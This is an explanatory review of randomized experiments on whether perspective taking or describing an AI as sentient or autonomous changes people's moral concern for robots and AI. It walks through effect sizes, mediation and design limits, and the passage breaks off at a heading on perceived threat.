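# Experiments that try to change people's moral concern for robots and AI

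## What these experiments measure and how to read their results

Moral concern is the degree to which a person thinks that how a being is treated matters for that being's own sake. Most people feel a great deal of it for a child, a fair amount for a dog and almost none for a rock, and on average they place today's robots and chatbots nearer to the rock. Psychologists and robotics researchers have run randomized experiments to learn what raises or lowers that concern. Participants might imagine the life of an artificial worker, read that an AI can feel, hear a robot's story, watch someone damage a robot, or spend time with a chatbot. They then answer questions about how people ought to treat such beings. The experiments measure human attitudes and provide no evidence about whether any AI is sentient, that is, whether it can have good or bad experiences such as pleasure and pain.

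The field is young, and philosophers and legal scholars entered it before experimenters did. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, searched four scientific databases and Google Scholar in the late summer of 2020, screened 2,692 results and kept 294 relevant items. Philosophers and ethicists were lead authors of 82 of these, legal scholars of 49 and psychologists of only 20. Five papers reported surveys on whether artificial entities might one day warrant moral consideration, and agreement ranged from 9.4 to 70 percent. The surveys differed too much in their questions, countries and samples to show a trend. The early experiments mostly varied the machine's features, and people gave more consideration to robots that looked human, had emotional capacities, objected aloud to harm or seemed to act by themselves. Harris and Anthis noted a lack of data and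 called for experiments on the effect of "various messages and content", which several groups have since carried out.

### Interventions and random assignment

An intervention is something researchers give to one group of participants but not another to see whether the groups' answers then differ. It is often a vignette (a short written scenario), but it can also be an instruction, a set of facts, a video or a meeting with a robot.

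Surveys can show who cares about robots but seldom why. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, found that people who were more familiar with AI rated AI systems higher on moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly. Contact with AI may have made them care, people who already care may seek AI out, or a taste for science fiction may explain both. An earlier study of 167 students, which Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, has the same limitation. Students with prior experience of robots were more likely to say they would sign a petition for robot rights, but this doesn't show whether giving the other students that experience would have made more of them willing to sign.

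Random assignment spreads existing differences between people roughly evenly across the groups. If a computer randomly decides who reads that a robot can feel, both groups will have roughly equal numbers of science fiction fans, engineers and people who talk to their cars, as well as people with traits that no one thought to measure. A difference in the answers must then come from the intervention or from chance, and a statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

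### Changing the AI and changing the person

Two kinds of experiment have similar names. In one, researchers vary the AI they describe and ask people how they would treat it. In the other, they try to change a person's outlook on AI in general.

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) is a clear example of an experiment that changes the AI. It showed 1,163 people pairs of imaginary artificial beings that differed in features such as body, intelligence and emotional expression, and asked which of the two it would be more morally wrong to harm. All 11 features made harming a being seem more wrong, and a humanlike body and cooperative, emotionally responsive behavior had the largest effects. These results are useful to robot designers, but they don't show that anyone came to care more about AI, since participants had to pick one being even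 if they thought it was fine to harm both.

Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, gave people facts about the law, such as that a river in New Zealand holds legal rights, and kept the AI the same. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023), in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, had everyone read the same article about an emulation, a software copy of a human brain, working in a factory. Only the reading instructions differed, with one group told to practice perspective taking, which means deliberately imagining what another being thinks and feels.

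Some experiments describe one machine but ask moral questions about robots and AIs in general. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, where they described a fictional assistant as able or unable to feel. The description could affect answers to the moral questions only if participants generalized from that assistant to robots and AIs as a whole.

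The two designs support different conclusions about people's morals. Someone who judges it worse to harm a feeling robot than an unfeeling one may be applying a principle they already held to new facts. To show that the person's outlook has changed, researchers need to keep the AI the same or ask about AIs other than the one they described.

### What participants answer or do

Most outcomes in these experiments are ratings of agreement on a five- or seven-point scale, but some are measures of behavior. For example, in *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to strike a simple robot and measured their hesitation.

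| Outcome | Sample item or task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stated moral concern | Rating of the concern one should show for emulations, from "none at all" to "a great deal" | Ladak and colleagues (perspective taking) |
| Respect | "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" | Pauketat and colleagues |
| Fair treatment | "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to robots/AIs too" | Pauketat and colleagues |
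| Support for rights | "Robots should have the right to be paid for their work" | Lima and colleagues |
| Substratism | "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" | Ladak and colleagues (perspective taking) |
| Mind perception | "To what extent can this entity experience physical or emotional pain?" | Ladak and colleagues (ratings of 26 entities) |
| Behavior | Hesitation to strike a robot on request | Darling and colleagues |

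These measures are not interchangeable. The rating of stated concern is the most direct, and researchers can ask the same question about dogs, trees, rocks and family members to check whether an intervention has raised concern for artificial beings in particular or for everything. The fairness item has a longer history. Pauketat (2021), in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, traces its scale to 1993 and quotes a version with "Muslims" where the current item has "robots/AIs". Researchers have also used the scale for Jewish people, Roma people and insects.

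Substratism, by analogy with speciesism, means giving a being less moral weight because of the material its mind runs on. On a substratism scale, unlike a moral concern scale, a high score means less concern for artificial beings, so an intervention that increases concern should lower the score.

Support for rights is a less direct measure of moral concern, because people can want a machine to have a right for reasons unrelated to its welfare. Lima and colleagues included a right to hold assets, which some scholars favor so that courts could punish a robot by taking them. They also included protection against cruelty, which is often defended on the grounds that people who abuse robots may go on to abuse each other. Protection against cruelty was the only one of the 11 rights that participants supported at the start. An average across all 11 therefore mixes sympathy with views about liability,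 property and public order.

Behavior is an attractive measure because participants have to bear something when they act, if only embarrassment. What people say and what they do often differ, as is well documented, and Anthis and colleagues give the example of privacy, which people profess to value but do little to protect. They also point out that attitudes have consequences, since many people who never recycled voluntarily will vote for a recycling mandate. Donations would be a natural behavioral test. Pauketat reports that in research on animals, people who score high on speciesism prefer to give their money and time to human causes. Behavior also needs interpretation, since someone who hesitates to strike a robot may pity it, or may worry about breaking expensive equipment in front of the experimenter.

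### Why perceiving a mind is not the same as caring

Mind perception is the set of mental capacities that people attribute to a being, whether or not it has them. Psychologists commonly divide it into agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes sensations and emotions. Moral concern is a separate judgment about what people owe the being. The two usually go together, but a rise in mind perception is not itself a rise in moral concern.

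The best evidence on how much these measures differ is the 2025 rating study by Ladak and colleagues. They recruited 975 Americans and showed each of them 13 entities from a pool of 26. The pool held 14 AI systems, from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to ChatGPT, and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Participants rated each entity they saw from 0 to 100 on agency, experience, moral agency (the capacity to do right or wrong) and moral patiency (how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much it deserved moral concern).

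The AI systems scored very low on experience. ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock, and the highest-rated system, a robot puppy named Jennie, averaged 17. However, Jennie averaged 36 on moral patiency, and the Roomba scored 18 despite scoring 5 on experience. All the AI systems scored below an ant on moral patiency. The river is the most telling case, because participants gave it high moral patiency while crediting it with almost no mind.

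Among the AI systems, perceived agency and experience together accounted for 18 percent of the variation in moral patiency. A system rated ten points higher on experience tended to score about four points higher on moral patiency, compared with two points for the same difference in agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that having a physical body may explain some of the remaining variation, since the four AI systems with the highest moral patiency (Jennie, the humanoid Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and a Tesla car) all have one.

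Researchers' terms have not always distinguished mind perception from moral consideration. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, counted mind perception as one dimension of moral consideration. But their factor analysis, a method for finding which measures rise and fall together, separated it from two other dimensions, which they called psychological expansion and practical consideration. An experiment that changes only mind perception has changed what people believe about machines, but it doesn't show whether they would treat one any better.

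### How large is an effect?

Teams use different scales, such as seven-point and hundred-point ones, so researchers convert the difference between two group averages into a standardized effect, written *d*, by dividing it by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average.

Take an invented experiment. On a seven-point scale of moral concern, the comparison group averages 4.0 and the group that read a robot's story averages 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6 in each. Then

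*d* = (4.4 − 4.0) / 1.6 = 0.25.

If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 means that about 60 percent of the people who read the story score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 percent if the story made no difference. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who read the story has the higher score about 57 percent of the time. The two groups' scores overlap almost entirely. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so 0.25 is small, though a small shift across a whole population may still matter. Lima and colleagues report Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same measure with a correction for small samples.

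The value of *d* depends on the spread of scores as well as the shift, so a larger *d* does not always mean a larger shift. If the participants had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same 0.4 points would have given a *d* of 0.5. Detecting small effects also requires many participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.25 at the usual 5 percent threshold, researchers need about 250 participants in each group. With about 90 in each, as in the perspective-taking experiment, the chance is below 40 percent, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the intervention had no effect.

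### Checks, comparison arms and guesses

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether an intervention changed what it was supposed to change, which researchers want to know before asking whether it changed moral concern. Pauketat and colleagues asked participants to what extent a fictional assistant could feel. Describing the assistant as sentient had a very large effect on their answers (*d* = 2.91), but the effects on two measures of moral concern for AIs in general were only 0.24 and 0.26. Without the check, a reader might have attributed these small effects to participants skimming the description or refusing to go along with it. Together, the results show that people can accept that a machine in a story feels while changing their view of machines in general only slightly.

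The interpretation of any such number depends on the comparison group. In that experiment, the comparison group read that the assistant could not feel. The effect is therefore the difference between telling people that the assistant can feel and telling them that it cannot, which may be larger than the difference between telling them that it can feel and telling them nothing about feelings. It may be only modestly larger here, because people attribute little capacity for experience to real AI systems when they have been told nothing, but researchers could confirm this only by adding a third group that received no information about feelings.

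In research on perspective taking, the choice of comparison group can make an intervention look more effective than it is. Researchers typically told one group to imagine another person's feelings and a second group to stay objective and detached. According to a 2020 meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues, which Ladak and colleagues discuss, the resulting gap in compassion arose largely because the instruction to stay detached reduced the compassion people would otherwise have felt. Imagining the other person's feelings added little. Ladak and colleagues therefore added a group that received no instructions.

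Lima and colleagues had no untreated group. Their participants rated the 11 rights, read a few cards on the history or law of rights, and rated the same rights again some minutes later. Comparing each person's two sets of ratings removes differences between people, but not the other effects of answering twice. Asking twice invites a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who has just rejected robot rights, then reads that rivers and corporations have rights, and then sees the question again can hardly fail to see which answer the researchers hope for. Some participants will give that answer, and a few may resist it.

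No design fully removes the pressure participants may feel to give the answers they think researchers want. Showing each person only one version of the material helps, because it hides the contrast, and so does advertising the study blandly, as Pauketat and colleagues did when they recruited for a "Social Science Study". Comparing two equally pointed messages is also safer than comparing a message with nothing, because the pressure is then similar in both groups.

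### Mediation, or how an intervention might work

When an intervention raises moral concern, researchers use a statistical method called mediation analysis to try to split the effect into the paths by which it may have worked. In the perspective-taking experiment, the possible paths, or mediators, were empathic concern (warm, compassionate feeling toward another being) and self-other overlap (the closeness people express by choosing among pairs of more or less overlapping circles).

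Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an instruction raises empathic concern by 0.5 points, and that among people given the same instruction, each extra point of empathic concern goes with 0.4 points more moral concern. The indirect effect, which runs through compassion, is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. The total effect is the difference in moral concern between the groups, and the direct effect is the total effect minus the indirect effect. If the total is zero, the direct effect is −0.2, and the analyst concludes that something else about the instruction lowered moral concern. Ladak and colleagues reported a pattern of this kind. They found no overall difference between imagining the emulation's feelings and staying objective, because an unexplained benefit of staying objective offset the positive effect of imagining its feelings through compassion and closeness.

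Such a conclusion is much weaker than it looks. Random assignment lets the experiment show that the instruction affects compassion, but not that compassion affects moral concern, because participants weren't randomly assigned a level of compassion. People who already feel sympathy for machines will report more compassion and more concern, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they adjusted for personal distress, politics, education and other traits, several of the indirect effects shrank or lost statistical significance. Such adjustments can only account for traits that were measured. A proper test of whether compassion affects moral concern would need to raise compassion without changing anything else about the participant, which is hard to arrange.

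## Imagining the life of an emulated factory worker

Psychologists who want to reduce prejudice often ask people to imagine how a member of another group feels, a technique called perspective taking. Researchers have reported that it improves attitudes toward racial minorities, old people, people with disabilities and even the natural environment. The psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that perspective taking helps explain why societies have extended moral concern to more kinds of beings. Ladak and colleagues tested whether the technique works for farmed animals and artificial entities, for which most people still have little moral concern.

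### The story and the instructions

For the artificial case, the team recruited 273 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. Everyone first read about a future technology that scans human brains and builds working software models of them, called emulations. They then read an article about an emulation created to work in a factory. The article described its unpleasant working conditions, the psychological harm they caused, and how it was shut down when it became obsolete.

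The groups differed only in what they read just before the article. One group was told to take the emulation's perspective, "imagining how it feels about its situation", and to try to feel the full impact of what it had been through. The second group was told to avoid getting caught up in those feelings and to "remain objective and detached". The third group received no instructions. Ladak and colleagues predicted, in advance and on record, that the perspective takers would show more moral concern than either other group.

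| Average score | Take its perspective (91 people) | No instructions (93 people) | Stay objective (89 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for emulations (1–7) | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Substratism (1–7, higher means less concern) | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Focus on the emulation's feelings (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.40 | 2.71 |
| Empathic concern (1–7) | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Self-other overlap (1–7) | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |

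The third row, the manipulation check, shows that the instructions worked. Perspective takers focused most on the emulation's feelings and the objective group focused least, and all the differences were statistically significant.

### A difference close to zero

The results did not support the prediction. Moral concern for emulations was almost the same in all three groups. If the instructions had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about nine times in ten (*p* = .908). Substratism did not differ reliably either (*p* = .575). Perspective takers showed slightly less moral concern than people who had no instructions, but also slightly less substratism, a mixed result that one would expect from noise.

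The comparison with the no-instructions group matters most in practice, because anyone who tells a story about an AI can choose whether to add a request to imagine its feelings. Perspective takers averaged 0.10 points lower than this group, and the pooled standard deviation was about 1.88, so

*d* = (3.95 − 4.05) / 1.88 ≈ −0.05.

The standard error of *d* measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the true value. When *d* is small it depends almost entirely on the sizes of the two groups:

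standard error ≈ √(1/91 + 1/93) ≈ 0.147.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.24, or from roughly 0.6 points less concern to 0.4 points more on the seven-point scale.

With this standard error, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of a significant result only if the true effect was at least about 2.8 standard errors from zero, and 2.8 × 0.147 ≈ 0.41. That is more than three quarters of a point on the scale, a large effect to expect from a few sentences of instructions. Ladak and colleagues calculated a sample size beforehand, but for a regression with four predictors, not for a comparison between two of the three groups.

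The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but only weak evidence against a small one. The top of the interval, 0.24, is about the size of the effect Pauketat and colleagues found on moral concern for AIs in general when they described an assistant as sentient.

### Competitive mediation

Perspective taking did not change moral concern, but it increased the feelings that usually go with it. Perspective takers scored 0.52 points higher than the objective group on empathic concern, the average of their ratings of six feelings such as "compassionate" and "soft-hearted", and 0.51 points higher on self-other overlap. If compassion and closeness produce moral concern, perspective takers should have shown more of it too. Ladak and colleagues used mediation analysis to work out why they didn't.

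The paper reports standardized coefficients. Converted back to scale points, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Among people with the same instructions and the same self-other overlap, each extra point of empathic concern went with about 0.55 points more moral concern. By this path, perspective taking should have added 0.52 × 0.55 ≈ 0.29 points.
2. Each extra point of self-other overlap went with about 0.34 points more moral concern, which should have added another 0.51 × 0.34 ≈ 0.17 points.
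3. Perspective takers should therefore have finished about 0.46 points ahead of the objective group. They actually finished 0.09 points behind.
4. To close the gap, the model gives the objective group a direct advantage of 0.46 + 0.09 = 0.55 points, which comes from something other than compassion or closeness.

Statisticians call this pattern competitive mediation, because the indirect and direct effects have opposite signs. The direct effect was statistically significant (*p* = .008). Ladak and colleagues tentatively suggest that most participants had never thought much about what people owe to emulations. Staying detached may have let them consider their values carefully and conclude that it doesn't matter what a mind runs on. If so, asking people to be objective, which psychologists normally use as the unsympathetic comparison, might itself lead them to extend moral concern to artificial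 beings.

### Rival explanations

That half-point advantage is inferred by subtracting an estimated benefit from an observed difference of almost zero, so any error in the estimate changes the advantage by the same amount.

Confounding is the most likely source of error. If people who were already fond of machines reported both more compassion and more moral concern, the figures of 0.55 and 0.34 overstate the effect of those feelings. If the true figures were half as large, the indirect benefit would be 0.23 points and the hidden advantage of objectivity would shrink to 0.32. If compassion and closeness had no effect on moral concern, there would be no indirect benefit, and only the observed difference of 0.09 points would remain.

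In the paper's *Supplemental Materials*, the full set of controls reduced the standardized direct effect only from 0.14 to 0.12, and it stayed significant (*p* = .028). But controlling for personal distress alone (how upset the story made people) weakened the link between empathic concern and moral concern by about a third, and removed the link between empathic concern and substratism. None of the controls measured how participants felt about machines before the study, which is the most important confounder to rule out.

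A second problem is that a hidden benefit of staying objective would produce the same result as a hidden harm from perspective taking. Some readers may have resented being asked to imagine the inner life of a piece of software, or found it eerie. The group given no instructions helps separate the two possibilities. Compared with that group, staying objective had a standardized direct effect of 0.08 (*p* = .137) and perspective taking had one of −0.06 (*p* = .223). The supposed advantage of objectivity therefore comes almost equally from the two instructions, and neither effect is distinguishable from zero.

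The substratism scores are also evidence against the idea that detached readers reached a more inclusive view by reasoning. The scale measures the belief that artificial beings matter less than humans, so people who had decided that a mind's material is irrelevant should have scored lower on it. But the objective group averaged 4.16 and the no-instructions group 4.14, and objectivity had no significant direct effect on substratism in the mediation model (*p* = .702).

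The interval is so wide that chance could easily explain the lack of an overall difference. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the direct effect, which has a *p*-value of .008, though that value depends on the model being right.

A simpler explanation is that readers of a sad story tend to imagine the main character's feelings without being asked, so the instructions had little to add. All three groups read about a mistreated worker who is finally switched off. People with no instructions rated their focus on the emulation's feelings at 3.40 out of 5, and the explicit request raised this only to 3.80. But because every group read the article before rating emulations, the experiment cannot show how the article itself affected concern. It may even have reduced it. A backstory can make people gentler with a robot, but a description of exploitation can also lower concern for the exploited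 machine. Comparison with a fourth group that read only the background on brain scanning would have shown whether this story raised or lowered concern.

Participants also found the story hard to believe, rating it 2.51 out of 5 on average. People who find a scenario far-fetched may answer near the middle of the scale regardless of how they read the story. The team's other experiment helps test this explanation because it used the same instructions with a story that people believed.

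### The same instructions with a farmed pig

In that experiment, 271 Americans read an article about a pig that lived in a crowded indoor space, suffered physically and psychologically, and went to slaughter. They rated its believability at 4.32 out of 5. Moral concern for farmed pigs averaged 5.12 among perspective takers, 4.93 in the objective group and 4.72 with no instructions, and again the three groups did not differ significantly (*p* = .219). These instructions can therefore produce a null result even when participants find the article believable.

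The pig result looks a little more promising. Compared with no instructions, perspective taking had an effect of about *d* = 0.26, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.55. It also increased self-other overlap relative to no instructions, which it didn't do for the emulation. Ladak and colleagues speculate that instructions to take another's perspective work best when the other is neither very close to us nor very remote. On this account, people imagine the feelings of those close to them unprompted and need instructions to do it for a pig, but instructions may not be enough for software that may exist one day. That is plausible, but the two experiments can't establish it. The effects differ by about 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.21, so the difference could well be due to chance.

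The pig study also contains the best evidence that objectivity helps. People told to stay objective scored 2.86 on speciesism, compared with 3.27 for people given no instructions, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (*p* = .036). Because people were assigned to these groups at random, the comparison needs no mediation model. But it was one of several comparisons, the test across all three groups was not significant (*p* = .097), and no similar difference appeared with the emulation. A larger experiment comparing objectivity with no instructions would be worth running.

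### What the instructions do to empathy for humans

The weak effect of asking people to imagine an emulation's feelings is less surprising given that the same request had little effect in studies of human targets. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020), the meta-analysis that prompted the no-instructions group, combined 177 effect sizes from 85 papers in which participants learned about a person in distress. Compared with giving no instructions, asking participants to remain objective lowered empathic concern by almost half a standard deviation (*g* = 0.45, interval 0.35 to 0.55). Asking them to imagine the person's feelings raised it by only 0.08 (interval −0.02 to 0.17).

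McAuliffe and colleagues found 107 comparisons between these two instructions, with an average effect of 0.68, but only 18 between imagining the other's feelings and receiving no instructions. They suspect that the 0.68 is inflated, because 90 of the 107 comparisons were statistically significant, more than expected from studies of their size. This suggests that some nonsignificant results were never published.

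The meta-analysis covered only human targets, left out hypothetical scenarios and measured compassion, not moral concern, so its results do not transfer directly to emulations. McAuliffe and colleagues suggested that instructions might have a larger effect for targets who do not normally attract empathy, and Ladak and colleagues based their prediction partly on that suggestion. They found that taking the emulation's perspective raised empathic concern by about 0.14 standard deviations compared with no instructions, while staying objective lowered it by about 0.21. Neither difference was significant. The first is slightly larger than the corresponding effect for human targets, and the second is less than half as large. This fits the idea that people have less spontaneous sympathy for software to suppress, but groups of about 90 are too small to confirm it.

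If the true effect on moral concern were as small as 0.08, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. An effect that small would hardly be worth the effort of adding the instructions.

### Perspective taking with robots

Other experiments have asked people to take a robot's perspective, but most measured outcomes other than moral concern. *Diversity Training With Robots* (Wullenkord and Eyssel, 2022) adapted a workplace diversity exercise to teams of humans and robots. Perspective taking backfired, while asking people to suppress their stereotypes reduced negative attitudes toward robots.

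Ikeda (2024), in *Exploratory Investigation of the Effects of Perspective Taking and Awareness of Vulnerability*, showed 360 people in Japan a picture of NAO, a humanoid robot, and gave them five and a half minutes to describe a day in its life. Some wrote from the robot's point of view, some were reminded that severe damage to it would be permanent, some did both and some did neither. The groups did not differ in anxiety about robots, in how friendly and familiar the robot seemed, or in how much of a mind they thought it had, where the four averages ranged from 3.36 to 3.55 out of 7. The design shares a limitation with the emulation study, because even the comparison group spent several minutes imagining the robot's day, so Ikeda could measure only what the change of viewpoint added.

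Showing people a robot's viewpoint may work better than asking them to imagine it. Hang, Ono and Yamada (2022), in *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior*, had people watch one robot help another from the viewpoint of either the helper or the robot being helped. Participants then played a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has to accept it. Those who had seen the scene as the robot being helped gave more to a robot, but not to another human participant. Giving is closer to moral concern than anxiety or familiarity is. But the study compared the two viewpoints only with each other, so seeing through the helper's eyes may instead have made people less generous.

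The most vivid method lets people see through a robot's eyes. In *Embodiment into a robot increases its acceptability* (Ventre-Dominey, Gibert and colleagues, 2019), participants wore a headset that showed them the view from a robot facing a mirror. They felt closer to the robot and liked it more when its head moved with their own than when it stayed still or moved out of step. Closeness was measured with the same overlapping circles that Ladak and colleagues used. The results held for both a humanoid robot and one that looked like a cartoon character. The two experiments were very small, and part of the difference in liking arose because people liked the robot less after the mismatched sessions, much as instructions to stay objective lower compassion in studies of human targets. Ventre-Dominey and colleagues did not ask how anyone ought to treat the robot. A doctoral project on George Mason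 University's *VPT* page is using virtual reality to study whether people can develop more empathy for robots, with data collection running through fall 2026.

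## Describing an AI as able to feel or to act on its own

Experimenters can also change the facts of a story to alter what people believe about the machine, for example by telling them that it can feel or that it chooses its own goals. Pauketat and colleagues tested both kinds of information in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults, recording their predictions and methods in advance. All four concerned an invented "smart artificial assistant" called Corion. The team wanted to separate feelings from independence, which films and news reports tend to present together.

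### Corion and its workday

Three pilot studies with 374 people first explored what autonomy and sentience mean to non-specialists. People linked autonomy with independence, self-control and making one's own choices. Their idea of sentience was broader, centering on pleasure, pain and moods but also including self-awareness, humanlike intelligence and even free will. Someone who learns only that an AI is sentient may therefore assume it is autonomous too.

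Participants read seven statements about Corion and a short example. The text that described Corion as having a capacity matched the text that described it as lacking that capacity.

| | Corion has the capacity | Corion lacks the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: a statement | "can turn themselves on at any time" | "cannot turn themselves on ever" |
| Autonomy: the example | A cool breeze enters the room. Corion switches on, gives up its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat | Corion is off when the breeze arrives and stays off until someone needs a calculation |
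| Sentience: a statement | "has unlimited sensing capacities" | "does not have any sensing capacities" |
| Sentience: the example | The breeze gives Corion intense pleasure, and it stays content for a long time | Corion feels nothing when the breeze arrives |

Everyone then read the same account of Corion's workday. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss told Corion it was being blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime, although all its colleagues could stop.

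Participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind from 0 to 100. They also answered questions about robots and AIs in general on seven-point scales. Six items covered respectful treatment, including whether it is wrong to damage robots without their consent, and three covered fairness. Two more scales measured how harmful participants thought AI was and how strongly they supported bans on advanced AI.

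The two moral scales therefore measure how far the effect of reading about Corion spreads to machines in general, and concern for Corion itself may have changed much more. The workday story may also have narrowed the differences between groups, because even the version of Corion that cannot feel has colleagues and a grievance.

### One capacity at a time

Experiment 1, with 254 people, varied Corion's autonomy and left its feelings out of the description. Experiment 2, with 256 people, varied its sentience and left out its autonomy. The table gives the effects as *d*.

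| Outcome | Autonomy (Experiment 1) | Sentience (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy of Corion | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Perceived sentience of Corion | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Mind perception | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Respect for AIs | 0.44 | 0.24 (*p* = .054) |
| Fairness toward AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Perceived harm from AI | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

The sentience text raised the average rating of Corion's capacity to feel from 6 to 69 out of 100. It raised the fairness score by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale and the respect score by about a third of a point. The respect result narrowly missed significance, but its confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.69 points, is similar to that of the fairness result, so the difference in significance matters little.

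Spillover probably explains part of the contrast between 2.91 and 0.26. The contrast may also arise because people can accept that a being feels without caring much about it. Many people recognize that animals are sentient but treat them badly, and *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) raises the possibility that people would treat sentient AIs the same way.

Autonomy had the larger effect on both moral scales, which is odd if moral concern depends mainly on whether a being can suffer. But each estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, so the gap of 0.20 between the two effects on respect has a standard error of about 0.18 and could easily be due to chance.

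The two experiments also didn't separate the effects of sentience and autonomy. People who read that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher than those who read that it was not, although neither group had read anything about its feelings. People who read that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. Each text may therefore have affected moral concern partly by changing beliefs about the capacity it didn't mention.

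### Both capacities in one description

Experiments 3 and 4 therefore specified both capacities for every participant, describing Corion as having neither, only autonomy, only sentience, or both. Experiment 3 had 741 participants and named the capacities. Experiment 4 had 1,451 participants and left out the names, in case they clashed with people's own ideas of what the words mean.

Pauketat and colleagues report these results as *F* values, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. For a comparison of two groups, *F* is the square of the familiar *t* statistic, so it converts to an approximate *d*:

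*d* ≈ √*F* × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

In Experiment 3, the effect of sentience on the respect scale had an *F* of 30.91, with 356 people who read that Corion could feel and 385 who read that it could not. This gives

*d* ≈ √30.91 × √(1/356 + 1/385) ≈ 5.56 × 0.0735 ≈ 0.41.

The same calculation gives 0.28 for Experiment 4. Sentience had effects of 0.26 and 0.24 on the fairness scale. Autonomy had effects of 0.22 and 0.24 on respect, and of 0.14 (*p* = .060) and 0.18 on fairness.

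Each figure is an average. The 0.28, for example, averages the effect of sentience when Corion was autonomous and when it was not. The effect differed significantly between these two cases, which is called an interaction, on both moral scales in Experiment 4 and on the fairness scale in Experiment 3. We can estimate from the *F* values how many standard deviations each group scored above the people who read that Corion had neither capacity.

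| What Corion had | Respect, Exp. 3 | Fairness, Exp. 3 | Respect, Exp. 4 | Fairness, Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Sentience only | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

In Experiment 4, the group that read about both capacities scored 0.52 higher on respect, less than the 0.83 expected if the separate effects of 0.40 and 0.43 had added up. On fairness, it scored barely higher than the group that read about sentience alone. Concern was reliably lowest when Corion had neither capacity. The prediction that concern would be highest when Corion had both was only partly supported in Experiment 3 and not supported in Experiment 4.

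People may think an AI deserves basic consideration once it has some kind of mind, so a second capacity changes little. But the pattern could also come from the group told that Corion had neither capacity. Its members read fourteen statements about what Corion could not do, which may have pushed their concern below its usual level.

The difference of 0.43 for sentience alone might arise because saying Corion was sentient raised concern, because denying it lowered concern, or both. The design can't distinguish these explanations, because no group read only about Corion's workday. Denying autonomy may lower concern more than denying feelings does, because Ladak and colleagues' participants thought real AI systems had some ability to plan and act but hardly any feelings.

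The results for autonomy alone are the most surprising in the table. These participants were told explicitly that Corion could not feel, but in Experiment 4 they showed nearly as much concern for AIs as people who were told that it could. Some may not have fully believed the denial, since describing Corion as autonomous still raised perceived sentience by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Others may have thought that a being with its own goals deserves respect whether or not it can feel. Answers on the respect scale could reflect this view, because its question about consent makes little sense for a machine that cannot choose.

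One version of the paper gives 114 failed attention checks in Experiment 4 for the group with neither capacity, but the correct figure must be 14. The team recruited 1,530 people, lost 13 to a technical error and kept 1,451, which leaves only 66 exclusions for failed checks, and the other three groups account for 52 of those (9, 22 and 21). The difference matters because so much depends on this group. Losing 114 people from it could have made it differ from the others before anyone answered a moral question, but with 14 exclusions the comparison is sound.

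### The pooled effect of 0.92

Pauketat and colleagues also combined their four experiments in a meta-analysis and report an overall effect of 0.92 for sentience and 0.72 for autonomy. Each figure is an average across seven outcomes, including the manipulation checks, mind perception, perceived harm and support for bans, so it does not measure the effect on moral concern. People will be far more likely to say that Corion can feel if they have just read that it can, and averaging that very large effect with a small effect on fairness gives a figure that represents neither effect accurately.

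Describing an AI as sentient has an average effect of about 0.31 on respect and 0.25 on fairness, counting only the moral scales and weighting each experiment by its sample size. Describing an AI as autonomous has an average effect of about 0.26 on respect and 0.18 on fairness. An advocate who expected an effect of 0.92 would overestimate the effect on moral concern about threefold.

The separate averages also weaken the conclusion that sentience increases moral consideration more than autonomy does. The averages for sentience are higher by only 0.06 or 0.07 on the two scales, differences that could easily be due to chance. Pauketat and colleagues repeated their analysis without the ratings of Corion's autonomy and sentience and found consistent results, but they kept mind perception, which sentience raised by about two standard deviations or more in every experiment. Sentience clearly does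 more than autonomy to make people see a mind in an AI, but it remains unclear whether it also does more to make them care about the AI.

### Perceived threat and support for bans

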